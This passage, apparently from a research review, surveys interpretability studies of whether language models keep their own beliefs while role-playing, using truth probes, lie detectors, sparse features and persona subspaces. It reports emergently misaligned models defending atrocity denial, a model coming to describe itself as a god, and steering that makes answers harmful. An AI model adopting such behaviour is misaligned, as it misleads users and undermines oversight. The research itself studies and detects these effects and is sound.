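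The same update reports that many sparse features respond to grammar or particular words, and that even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations to interpret. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the average activation of each turn. In a test on Qwen-2.5-7B, a judge preferred these features to per-token features as descriptions of a whole turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, succeeding 74% of the time compared with 95% for per-token features. The averages would suit the lighthouse transcript, where the aside fills the whole third reply, better than a long speech with a one-sentence aside.

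## What a model represents as true while playing a character

A chat model playing Charles Darwin will readily say that light travels through the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space. The ordinary Assistant would call this false. If the model's activations still mark the statement as false while it speaks as Darwin, part of its own view has persisted during the role, much as some Assistant features stay active when Gemma speaks as a janitor or a dog. If they mark it as true, the role has changed how the model represents the statement internally as well as what it says.

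### How a truth probe works

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false using only a model's activations. Many later studies follow the design that Marks and Tegmark (2023) used in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models thousands of short, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. They recorded the activation at the end of each statement, then took the difference between the average for true statements and the average for false ones.

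Marks and Tegmark chose to study activations at the end of the sentence after swapping activations between two texts. One text ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by a prompt for the label "TRUE" or "FALSE". The other was the same but with Toronto in place of Chicago. Copying single activations from the Toronto text into the Chicago text changed the model's answer mainly at three places: the city's name, the end of the sentence and the point just before the label. The activations at the name probably identify the city, and those before the label contain the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore inferred that the activations at the end of the sentence store whether the whole claim is true.

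True sentences are usually more predictable than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth might only detect likely wording. Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that ending makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, probability and truth correlated at −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, whereas truth probes from the larger models generally worked on new topics. Adding a truth probe's direction to the 13B model's activations for false translations also moved the model's labels 85% of the way to those it gave true ones.

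Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". That distinction matters when a model plays someone from 1882. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network learned to separate the two because doing so helped it predict what came next. If large models acquire their truth directions in this way, the directions may partly encode how reliable the surrounding text is, and a role-play could change that.

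### Darwin's beliefs and the model's

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied truth probes to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B playing 15 historical characters. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a difference between the two groups should reflect what the character believed.

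The researchers created the characters in four ways and added a fifth kind of model for comparison:

- Prompting: a system prompt describes the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- Examples in context: up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, written in the first person, come before the test without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning: the model trains on 300 replies that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.
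- Open Character Training: a stronger model answers questions under a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. The model under study learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trains on descriptions of itself written as the character.
- Emergent misalignment: training on bad medical advice makes the model broadly malicious, as insecure code can. The model plays no historical character.

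When asked about its name, birthplace and occupation, Llama answered as the character in 100% of replies with a system prompt, 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, and about half with 32 examples in context.

To compare the models, Sturgeon and colleagues put the probe scores on a common scale:

z = (score − mean of false statements) / (mean of true statements − mean of false statements)

A typical false statement has a z of 0 and a typical true one has a z of 1. For example, if false statements average −3 on a probe and true ones average 5, training that moves the claim about the ether from −1 to −0.6 raises its z from 0.25 to 0.30, a lift of 0.05. The researchers trained a new probe on each model with changed weights, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction.

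The table gives the results for Llama. For the last two columns, the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

| Method | Change in truth reading | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
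| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning therefore made the model play Darwin convincingly while hardly changing what it represented as true. Sturgeon and colleagues report the same for prompting and examples in context. They suggest that these methods select a character the model can already simulate, whereas emergent misalignment changes what the model represents as true about the world.

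The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The 0.28 is an average over the two most affected of 13 categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers all 13. The misaligned models also defended harmless factual errors at high rates, so part of that 56% reflects a general tendency to defend errors. The paper describes the 0.124 as a lift in one passage and as the difference between the changes for believed and rejected falsehoods in another.

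Training budget does not seem to explain the contrast between a character and a misaligned model. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and number of examples as for the misaligned models. The Lovelace model defended the character's false beliefs in at most 10% of tests, while the misaligned models defended theirs in 33% to 49%. In Llama, the Lovelace model's truth readings also moved less.

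The evidence that a role changed the model's worldview is strongest for Open Character Training. Llama models trained this way denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and their probes scored truths that the character's era had rejected lower than truths it had accepted. The lighter methods produced no such drop in probe scores. But these scores depend on the probe. At layer 56, believed falsehoods scored 0.201 higher than rejected ones with a retrained probe, but only 0.04 higher with the original one. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute most of this difference to calibration, because the original probe's direction gave a gap of 0.39 after they reset the zero and one points of its scale on the trained model.

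They also treat a rotated truth direction as a possible sign that a model's worldview has changed. At layer 56, the cosine similarity between the new and original directions was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment, and 0.40 after Open Character Training. Open Character Training rotated the direction most, but the truth readings moved less than under emergent misalignment. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor measure of how far a model has adopted new beliefs.

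### Why the protection gap can be large

The paper also reports a "protection gap", which can look like evidence of much deeper belief. It is the change in the score for falsehoods the character would believe minus the change for falsehoods the character would reject:

gap = Δ(believed) − Δ(rejected)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap in raw probe scores was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for prompting, 0.56 for Open Character Training and 0.46 for in-context examples. These gaps are not measured on the scale from false to true.

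A gap between falsehoods the character would believe and those it would reject can also open without any claim moving towards "true". With a system prompt, scores at layer 30 fell for every kind of statement that the researchers list. Scores for falsehoods the character would believe fell by 0.91 and scores for those it would reject fell by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. Scores for statements that have always been true fell by 2.38. The researchers describe this as protection because scores for the character's beliefs fell the least.

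The general fall in scores is unsurprising. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context can considerably shift a statement's position along a truth direction. The long description of Darwin adds a lot of context, and the chat format also shifts the scores.

Even the selective part of the effect depends only partly on the individual character. Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the 32 facts about each character's life with facts about the other characters. In Llama at layer 30, the gap was 0.67 with these swapped facts, 0.88 with the correct facts, and 0.33 with encyclopaedia-style facts on neutral subjects. Any historical biography evidently makes old beliefs score relatively higher. In Qwen, only the correct facts produced a positive gap.

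### Taking back a claim in character

In the challenge test, the user says, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model then judges whether the speaker defended the claim, retracted it, hedged or answered incoherently. The fine-tuned Llama characters defended 14.2% of the falsehoods they should have believed. The other 85.8% includes hedges as well as retractions.

Sturgeon and colleagues report that the models often took a claim back without leaving the role. Suppose the lighthouse keeper says that foul air off the marsh gives people fever, as many people in 1850 believed. When the user challenges him, he might reply, "Then I'll not swear to it. Cleverer men than I may know the cause." He has moved closer to what the Assistant would say, with no bracketed aside or mention of AI. The model's own view can therefore show even while it stays in character.

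Asides were unlikely in this experiment because the prompt used to generate the fine-tuning data forbade breaking character or mentioning AI, and the researchers discarded replies that did either. A model trained on this data would probably express any doubt in the character's voice.

Some retractions may be faithful role-play. The prompt for Darwin, for example, describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, so he would be expected to defer to experts. But modesty alone should lead characters to defend true claims no more firmly than false ones. The same characters defended 64.9% of claims that were accepted in their era and are still true, which suggests that present-day truth affects how firmly they speak. Their supposed beliefs also mattered, since they defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods they would have rejected.

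The probe predicted some of this behaviour. The fine-tuned characters defended about 7% of the falsehoods they should have believed when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation within each character averaged only 0.21. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers used how much training had changed each score instead of the score itself, so it does not come entirely from some claims being more plausible to begin with.

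Plausibility is still a problem for the probes. After persona fine-tuning, believed falsehoods scored 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.86 for statements true both then and now. Fine-tuning had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above a typical false statement. Respectable scientific theories that turned out to be wrong may sound truer than the plain errors in the probes' training data.

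Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their original probes on plain text and used them on text in chat format. In Llama, the probes worked well at layer 56 but performed at chance from layers 24 to 30, which weakens the paper's layer 30 results.

### The character's own words

Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in a user's message and took the reading at the statement's last token. This measures how the model represents a claim someone else makes to Darwin, not one he makes himself. They report similar results from scoring the statements in the model's own turn, but the model still had not chosen to make those statements.

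*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) later tested probes on characters' own replies. The study collected 8,916 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered yes-or-no questions as the Assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a wizard and a medieval physician. The researchers measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true reply above a randomly chosen false one. On this measure, 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always scores the false reply higher.

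A probe of the kind that Marks and Tegmark built scored 0.628 in Llama, not far above chance. A version trained on statements in chat format scored 0.899, so much of the first probe's weakness came from the change of format. But in this test, every true reply followed the Assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. To rule this out, Von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after the character's prompt. One existing probe, which relies on asking the model whether it has just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The chat-format truth probe fell only from 0.899 to 0.885.

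Another test explains some of the failures. The user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe rates two replies: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The original-style truth probe scored 0.070 on items like these, almost always rating the wrong answer higher. In ordinary training data, the true reply is also the one the model is supposed to give, but a model told to play a flat-earther breaks the instruction if it says the Earth is round.

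The researchers then trained a new probe partly on examples in which a system prompt demanded wrong answers, with each answer labelled by whether it was correct. It scored 0.976 in Llama when both replies followed the character's prompt. In all three models it stayed at or above 0.900. So when the model speaks as a flat-earther, a suitable probe can still use its activations to tell the Assistant's answer from the character's.

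This makes it unlikely that a short role-play completely replaces the Assistant's knowledge. But a network might need to represent the Earth's real shape to write a character who is wrong about it, so this does not show that an Assistant persists while the model plays a flat-earther. The same information could also be available whether or not the model is about to leave the role.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

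Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report a much larger effect. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and asked it yes-or-no questions at different points in a conversation. For each question, they supplied both answers in turn and took a reading at the word "Yes" or "No". They summed the differences between the scores φ for the correct answer a⁺ and the wrong answer a⁻ to each question q:

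margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means that the correct answers lie further towards "true" than the wrong ones. A question adds 5 to the margin if its correct answer scores 3 and its wrong answer −2, and subtracts 5 if those scores are swapped.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin on other questions soon became negative. As in the test with brackets, their probe may have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a new probe to also identify true answers on opposite day.

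The improved probe still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness and eventually claims to have inner experience. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but roughly unchanged for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Gemma's answers changed in the same way, with its accuracy on questions about chakras falling from 77.8% before the conversation to 0% after, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

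For the consciousness result, Lampinen and colleagues count "no" as the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?", meaning conscious sensations, though philosophers could dispute that. They included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

For both conversations, the researchers replayed existing scripts as if Gemma had written its side. When they held a similar conversation about consciousness in which Gemma wrote its own replies, the readings changed in much the same way. A role in the model's past turns therefore seems to be enough to change the readings, even if the model didn't write those turns.

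In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's truth readings swung depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a lasting change in belief. It implies that a truth reading could also change as soon as a model steps out of character to make an aside.

They also tested something close to an aside. At the end of the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and a scripted reply criticises the earlier claims. This moved the topic readings substantially back towards the correct answers, but not far enough to make the margin positive. The margin for general questions unexpectedly shrank. When a model steps back from a role, its readings may therefore not return at once to what they were before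 the role began. But the criticism followed a request from the user, and the readings came from questions asked afterwards, not from the words of the criticism.

Openly fictional text had much less effect. When the model wrote a science-fiction story at a user's request about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more when the text casts it in a role than when the pretence is explicit. The timing of the questions may also matter. The story is over when the user asks about the sun, so the Assistant can answer as itself, whereas the speaker who claimed to be a god is still part of the conversation when the next question comes.

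### Do the findings conflict?

One study found that a model can play Darwin convincingly while its truth readings stay almost unchanged, and another found that a few turns of conversation can reverse them. Both can be right because the conditions differed. Sturgeon and colleagues told the model who it was but included no argument for the ether in the prompt. The chakra conversation included several turns of assertions like the ones the researchers then tested. Even there, most facts outside the topic kept their readings, as Darwin's falsehoods did under persona fine-tuning.

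The studies also differ in where they measured: the Darwin study took its main readings from a statement in a user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from an answer in the model's own turn. An answer commits the current speaker to what it says, so its reading may be more sensitive to the role the model is playing.

That cannot be the whole explanation. The improved probe from von Klinski and colleagues also scored replies in the model's own turn, and it still separated true from false in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readings reversed in the chakra conversation. Both teams had trained their probes on examples with instructions to answer incorrectly. The clearest remaining difference is that von Klinski and colleagues used a short system prompt and a single question, while the other team used a conversation of several turns. The teams also read different tokens and asked different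 questions, so the length of the role-play is only a likely cause.

A researcher could easily test this directly by having the model defend the ether as Darwin for ten turns, then applying both probes to claims about the ether and to Darwin's other mistaken beliefs. If the readings reversed only for the ether claims, the conversation would have changed how the model represented that topic without giving it Darwin's whole outlook. If only one probe's readings reversed, the original disagreement would have more to do with the probes than with role-play.

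The oil and the supply boat in the lighthouse conversation are invented, so there is no real fact for a truth probe to check. A better test sentence would be one that the keeper and the Assistant disagree on, such as his claim about marsh air and fever. But a probe reading of "true" or "false" would not by itself show which of them is speaking, because the keeper can retract the claim in character, and the reading can change over a long conversation while the keeper is still speaking.

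### Knowledge the character should not have

A model's knowledge can also appear in a character's lines without any challenge from the user. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes in which someone speaks near a character who cannot hear or understand them. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who knows no Spanish, what the mechanics said. To allow for lucky guesses, each scene has a second version with a different object and place, and Zhang subtracts how often replies mention the second version's details.

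By this measure, characters played by 11 open-weight models used what was said in a language they did not know at a rate 66.7 percentage points above guessing. For speech they could not hear, the rate was 72.2 points above guessing. One character said that he couldn't understand a word, then mentioned the parking lot. Most models answered correctly when asked outside the role what the character could perceive. Five of the six proprietary models seldom made this mistake, so role-play does not inevitably cause it.

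Here the hidden facts were in the prompt, whereas a model learns in training that the ether does not exist. Zhang also measured only the replies, not activations. Still, the leaks show that a model can use information a character lacks when writing that character's lines. The leak was only about 6 points smaller when the models wrote the same line as the scene's author instead of playing the part, so it may come from writing with the whole scene in view in either role, and does not require an Assistant speaking through the character.

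## Whether the signals track the speaker or the wording

In the lighthouse conversation, the keeper speaks in short, plain statements about oil, wicks and weather, while the aside opens with a bracket, mentions AI and invites the user to carry on. A direction that responded only to brackets, or only to talk of the sea, would therefore change at the aside even though it didn't represent who is speaking.

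As a simplification, treat the difference in activations between the aside and a keeper's line as a sum:

difference ≈ speaker + style + topic

A direction built by subtracting averages can combine the changes of speaker, style and topic. Suppose the change of speaker contributes 3 units along one direction, the change of style contributes 4 along a perpendicular direction, and the topic contributes nothing. The resulting direction is (3, 4), with length 5, and the projection rises by 5 at the aside. If the keeper stayed in character but switched to modern English, the projection would rise by 3.2. If the Assistant stepped out of the story but kept the keeper's manner of speaking, it would rise by only 1.8, so a change of style alone would look more like an aside than a change of speaker alone.

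To test whether a signal tracks the speaker or the wording, a researcher can change the speaker while keeping the words the same, and change the words while keeping the speaker the same. A signal that tracks the speaker should change a lot in the first comparison and only a little in the second.

The usual way of building these directions doesn't separate the speaker from the wording, because it averages activations over whole replies. Using many questions averages out much of what varies between a role's answers, but not what they have in common. If a bard always answers in verse, the verse remains in the bard's average, and any manner of speaking that most characters share remains in the direction built from those averages.

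### Signals that follow the writing

Several results suggest that the distinction between speaker and wording matters in practice. Lu and colleagues produced theatrical prose by steering far from the Assistant. They also compared the Assistant Axis with directions for 240 traits. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits towards the Assistant's end included "transparent" and "grounded", while those at the other end included "enigmatic" and "dramatic". In Gemma 2 27B, "poetic" was among the five traits least similar to the default Assistant. These words can describe either a person or a writing style.

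Two other results fit this explanation. Base Gemma, which has no trained Assistant, produced nearly the same map of characters from the same replies, which could happen if much of the map reflected the writing itself. When Yoo and colleagues changed only the language of the conversation, Qwen's average projection onto the English axis fell, even though the Assistant was still speaking.

Among the sparse features, feature 133, which *Many Are My Names* links to immersed writing, gives the clearest reason to doubt that the signals track the speaker. It was active in only 45% of samples for Jane, the English teacher, compared with at least 97.5% for the other characters, although every Jane sample used the same instruction to be her. In the Jane samples where it was active, its peak averaged 202, close to the dog's 210.

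Danilov and colleagues attribute this to Jane's similarity to the Assistant, which they measured by counting the tone and subject features each character shared with it. At layer 22, Jane shared about twice as many as expected if the features were distributed independently, while the robot shared about a third as many. In one of their printed examples, a user announces that an airline will pay for a broken luggage handle, and both Jane and the Assistant call the news "absolutely fantastic" and offer congratulations.

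Feature 133 may respond to physical scene-setting. Seven of the nine printed replies from the other characters open with a bracketed stage direction, such as whirring sounds or a wagging tail, but none of Jane's three replies do. A teacher's reply can easily omit such details. The examples are too few to settle the matter, and too similar, since they all express joy. Still, a fall in feature 133 during the lighthouse conversation could mean only that the keeper had stopped describing the scene.

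### Readings taken before the reply

Danilov and colleagues read their boundary features before the model writes the first word of its reply, so the readings cannot reflect the reply's wording. Because the boundary tokens are the same in every conversation, any difference in activation there must come from the text before them.

In two thirds of the samples, the Assistant and the characters received the same user message, word for word. Only the short system prompt (for example, "You are a dog named Poppy.") differed. In the remaining third, where the emotion concerned the model itself, the researchers adapted the message to the character.

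The user's wording in those adapted messages cannot account for most of the difference between the robot and the Assistant on feature 4360, a boundary feature. It was active in 90.8% of the robot's samples, the lowest figure for any character, and in 7.7% of the Assistant's. Even if all the robot samples in which it was inactive came from the identical messages, it would still have been active in 86% of the robot's samples from those messages. If all the Assistant samples in which it was active came from the identical messages, the Assistant's figure for those messages would be only 12%.

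Llama's counterpart, feature 101460, is also active at this boundary, and it separated Jane from the Assistant almost perfectly despite their similar styles. The contrast with feature 133 makes sense if feature 101460 depends on the instruction to play Jane and feature 133 depends on how Jane talks.

Features could also respond to the wording of the instruction itself. Danilov and colleagues replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" and kept a boundary feature only if it remained active in at least 40% of samples under each version. This filter removes features that depend on the exact phrase, but not those that respond to a word such as "dog", which stayed in the prompt, or to the presence of any instruction to play a part. They did not apply the filter to features at pronouns, because pronouns appear at different places in each sample.

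For stories, they also removed the request. In one version the user asked for a story, and in another the prompt supplied the opening of a story that Gemma had written earlier, which the model had to continue.

| Feature | Story requested | Story continued without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 133 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 101460 | 100% | 85.8% |

The average peak of feature 4360 fell from 86 to 9 although the model was still writing a story, so the feature seems to depend on someone asking for one. This fits its position between the request and the reply. The average peak of feature 133 fell only from 331 to 278. That feature is active over long stretches of the text itself, which was a story in both cases, so it seems to depend on the kind of writing.

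In the wider comparison between stories and role-play, about 60% of the features that Danilov and colleagues found only in stories held up when the request was reworded but failed when there was no request. Many of the apparent differences between a story's characters and an assigned character may therefore reflect how the task begins.

Neither Gemma feature clearly tracks the speaker. Feature 4360 might be active before the third reply in the lighthouse conversation only because the user's request to play the keeper is still in the context. Feature 133 stayed active in the continued stories, but those openings were already written as stories. The test can distinguish a request from a kind of writing, but not a kind of writing from the speaker who uses it.

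### The same words from two supposed writers

To test whether a signal tracks the speaker or the wording, the words have to stay the same while the description of their writer changes. Nadaf (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processed the finished answer twice, once after a prompt describing "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer. Nadaf confirmed that the answer's tokens were identical in both runs.

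Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer and subtracted:

δ = mean(after reckless prompt) − mean(after cautious prompt)

Both averages cover the same words, so averaging over tokens does not introduce a difference in wording here. Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code), each with a different pair of descriptions, and measured 24 layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. The four perpendicular directions that captured most of these vectors formed a four-dimensional space that the paper calls a persona subspace.

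The study also built subspaces for style, from contrasts such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and for topic. To compare two subspaces with k dimensions each, it used the angles θ between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of Qwen's 5,120-dimensional activations would overlap by about 4/5120, or 0.0008.

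The persona subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, so the model represented a reckless writer in similar ways whether the answer concerned medicine or code. But the style subspaces overlapped more, at 0.801, while the topic subspaces overlapped less, at 0.455. Since style was more consistent across domains than persona, consistency alone does not show that a signal tracks persona.

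Nadaf argues convincingly that this comparison is misleading. Formal language looks much the same in a medical answer and a financial one, so style subspaces should agree across domains. That agreement does not show whether the persona signal is a kind of style. The more relevant test is whether the persona directions lie among the style directions.

Nadaf combined the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each type of contrast (persona, style and topic). The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, so about 82% of it lay outside the style core and about 90% outside the topic core. Nadaf fixed the decision rule before the results. It required an overlap below 0.30, and it required persona to overlap with itself across domains more than twice as much as with style; the measured ratio was 2.8.

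Persona and style were still related. Random cores of this size would overlap by 0.0016, so the overlap with style was more than 100 times the chance level. Only the first one or two of the eight cosines were appreciable, so the cores shared one or two directions and differed in the rest. Measures such as the Assistant Axis reduce the speaker to a single direction. If that direction came from the shared part, it could be largely stylistic even if most of the persona core was not.

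The persona subspace also affected behaviour. When Nadaf added it to the unmodified model's activations, the share of answers judged harmful or otherwise misaligned rose from zero to 45.4% as the strength increased, and nearly all the replies remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. A difference in activations found when the wording is identical can therefore influence what a model writes next.

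The study is less direct evidence about asides because a reckless adviser and a cautious one may both be the Assistant. The contrast between them is therefore closer to the evil persona vector than to the difference between a keeper and the speaker who plays him. The subspace had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the model's assistant direction in the three layers Nadaf compared, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

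Although the answers were identical, the system prompts contained different words and could differ in length, and every token of the answer could attend to them. Part of δ may therefore be information about the word "reckless" carried forward from the prompt. Nadaf's test of whether persona and style were interchangeable is also statistically limited, because it relied on dividing eight subspaces into two groups of four, which can be done in only 70 ways. All the results come from one model.

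Qwen was also reading an answer generated under the neutral prompt, rather than writing one as a reckless or cautious writer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) has the same limitation. That study gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct 1,652 pieces of human-written advice, placed in the Assistant's turn, and compared the activations with directions for roles and traits. It treats the results as measurements of a model reading advice, not of the model's own character. In an aside, the model would be writing its own words, and its internal state could differ from its state while reading.

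### New topics and unfamiliar formats

A probe can also succeed by learning the topic of its examples. Gilg and colleagues tested for this in their work on preferences in Gemma-3-27B. After fitting a probe, they removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated the process. On new tasks from the same mixture of topics, the later probes predicted the model's preferences almost as well as the first.

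They then left out one of 13 topics during training and tested the probes on that topic. Only the first direction generalised. The later ones relied on patterns specific to the training topics. If a model likes writing poems and dislikes filling in forms, for example, a probe can do well by recognising verse, and testing it on more poems and forms will not expose the shortcut. A speaker probe fitted to conversations with lighthouse keepers and sailors could likewise learn to recognise talk of the sea rather than who is speaking.

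The later directions failed on new topics, but the second direction still tracked the preferences of different personas about as well as the first, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. A direction can contain information about a persona and still depend heavily on topic, so researchers need to test for both.

Researchers can also test probes on new formats. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to recognise which part of a conversation a token belongs to, such as the user's message, the Assistant's answer or its chain of thought. Chat software marks these parts with tags. In ordinary conversations, the tags and the style always go together, because users ask questions and the Assistant answers them. A probe trained on such conversations could therefore learn to recognise either the tags or the style.

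The researchers separated the speaker from the wording by placing each of a set of neutral web passages inside every kind of tag. Because the words were the same in each version, the probe could not use them to identify the tag. They also left the tags' own activations out of the training data. Some tags normally come later in a conversation, so the researchers added random filler text to keep the probe from relying on a token's position.

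Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it could classify both new passages of the same artificial kind and real conversations, which it had never seen in training. Testing on real conversations guards against a probe that has learned a quirk of the artificial examples. In correctly tagged conversations, the probes gave the user's text an average probability of 84% to 100% of being the user's, depending on the model, and the Assistant's answers an average probability of 93% to 100% of being the Assistant's.

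These probes would not identify the lighthouse aside, because the keeper and the Assistant both speak in the Assistant's turn, under the same tags. But a probe for asides has the same problem as one for tags. If every aside in its training data has brackets and every character speaks in dialect, accuracy on similar text would not show that the probe can identify the speaker rather than these cues.

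### Style as a clue to the speaker

A speaker signal can depend on style and still track the speaker, because style is often the best evidence readers have of who is talking. Ye and colleagues found that their probes gave similar readings after they removed the tags, which implies that models also infer the speaker largely from style.

This inference can go wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how six frontier models attribute writing to authors of different ages. It found that several confused register (how formally someone writes) with the writer's identity, and that three of the six performed at or below chance. It also cites Grieve's (2023) argument that people's writing is recognisable mainly because each person writes in a slightly different register. If so, register is evidence about who wrote a text, but the same person can change it.

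The experiment covers the models' answers, not their activations, but it suggests two explanations for feature 133's low rate with Jane. The feature may encode only a vivid style of prose. Or it may contribute to the model's estimate of who is speaking, which may lean towards the Assistant when Jane talks like an assistant. Both explanations predict a change in the feature's activity at an ordinary aside. Their predictions differ when style and speaker conflict, as when the keeper speaks plainly or the Assistant makes its aside in the keeper's dialect.

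The table lists the main signals and the controls relevant to this problem.

| Signal | Evidence that it goes beyond wording | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | almost unchanged when rebuilt from fewer roles and questions | projection changes with the language of the conversation |
| Gemma 4360 | separates characters from the Assistant after identical messages | mostly disappears when nobody requests the story |
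| Gemma 133 | active in stories with or without a request | active in only 45% of Jane's samples |
| Llama 101460 | separates Jane from the Assistant before the reply | may respond to the instruction to play a role |
| Nadaf's persona subspace | differs between supposed writers of identical words | contrasts reckless with cautious, not character with Assistant |
| Preference probe | first direction works on new topics | measures preferences, not who is speaking |
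| Tag probes | trained on identical words and work on real conversations | the keeper and the Assistant share the same tags |

The two boundary features, Gemma 4360 and Llama 101460, offer the best evidence that a model represents an assigned character separately from the wording of its reply. But both are measured before the reply begins, so they cannot capture an aside that starts partway through it. The Assistant Axis and feature 133 can be measured as the aside begins, but the evidence does not yet distinguish their response to a new speaker from their response to a new style of writing.

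## Whether the signals last from one turn to the next

In the fourth turn of the lighthouse conversation, the model plays the keeper again, and his line about the oil might be the same if the aside had never happened. A signal that rises at "I'm an AI" and drops back with the keeper's next word marks the aside but does not outlast it. A persisting stance would have to remain in the activations after the words that expressed it and affect what the model does later. Three tests can look for one:

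- The history test: the same next message gives different readings after different histories.
- The prediction test: the reading predicts later behaviour better than the visible text does.
- The intervention test: changing the internal state early, while leaving the text alone, changes later turns.

For the history test, a researcher could ask "How much oil is left?" after the original transcript and after a copy in which the keeper answers the third message in character. If the readings differ, the earlier exchange still has some effect. This result is easy to get, because the two transcripts contain different words and the model processes all of them.

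The prediction test is harder to pass. Every reading of the model's internal state depends on the transcript, so the useful comparison is with a forecast that a human reader or another language model makes from the words alone. If that forecast already identifies the conversations in which the keeper will step out of character again, the reading adds nothing.

Only the intervention test holds the words constant. A researcher would alter the activations during the aside, then stop altering them and check whether the keeper behaves differently a turn later.

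### A lasting state or a text read again

Language models have no memory between turns apart from the conversation. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that leading models fail to maintain a hidden state across turns even when a user tells them to. This fits the game of twenty questions in which the chatbot never settles on an object.

A model asked to play a lighthouse keeper could form an interpretation of that request and reuse it at later tokens, so that the stance persists across turns. But the request also remains at the top of the conversation, and the model may interpret it again each turn. A signal that stays high for ten turns fits both explanations, so it does not show that the stance persisted.

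A fading signal is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2024) in which models drifted from an assigned persona within a few turns because they attended less to the system prompt. The signal for the keeper could therefore fade from the activations because the model attends less to the original request, rather than because a separate state has ended.

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested what a model's internal state can carry once the original text is gone. The method records how an experience in one conversation changes the model's later layers, stores that change as a fixed shift, and adds it back in a later session on a similar subject. Qwen3.5-2B and 9B used the stored facts cleanly at most 15% of the time, compared with 96–98% when the facts were in the conversation. Jumle argues that attention recomputes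 the effect of earlier text for every question, whereas a stored shift is an average of those effects, so only content that does not depend on the question can survive.

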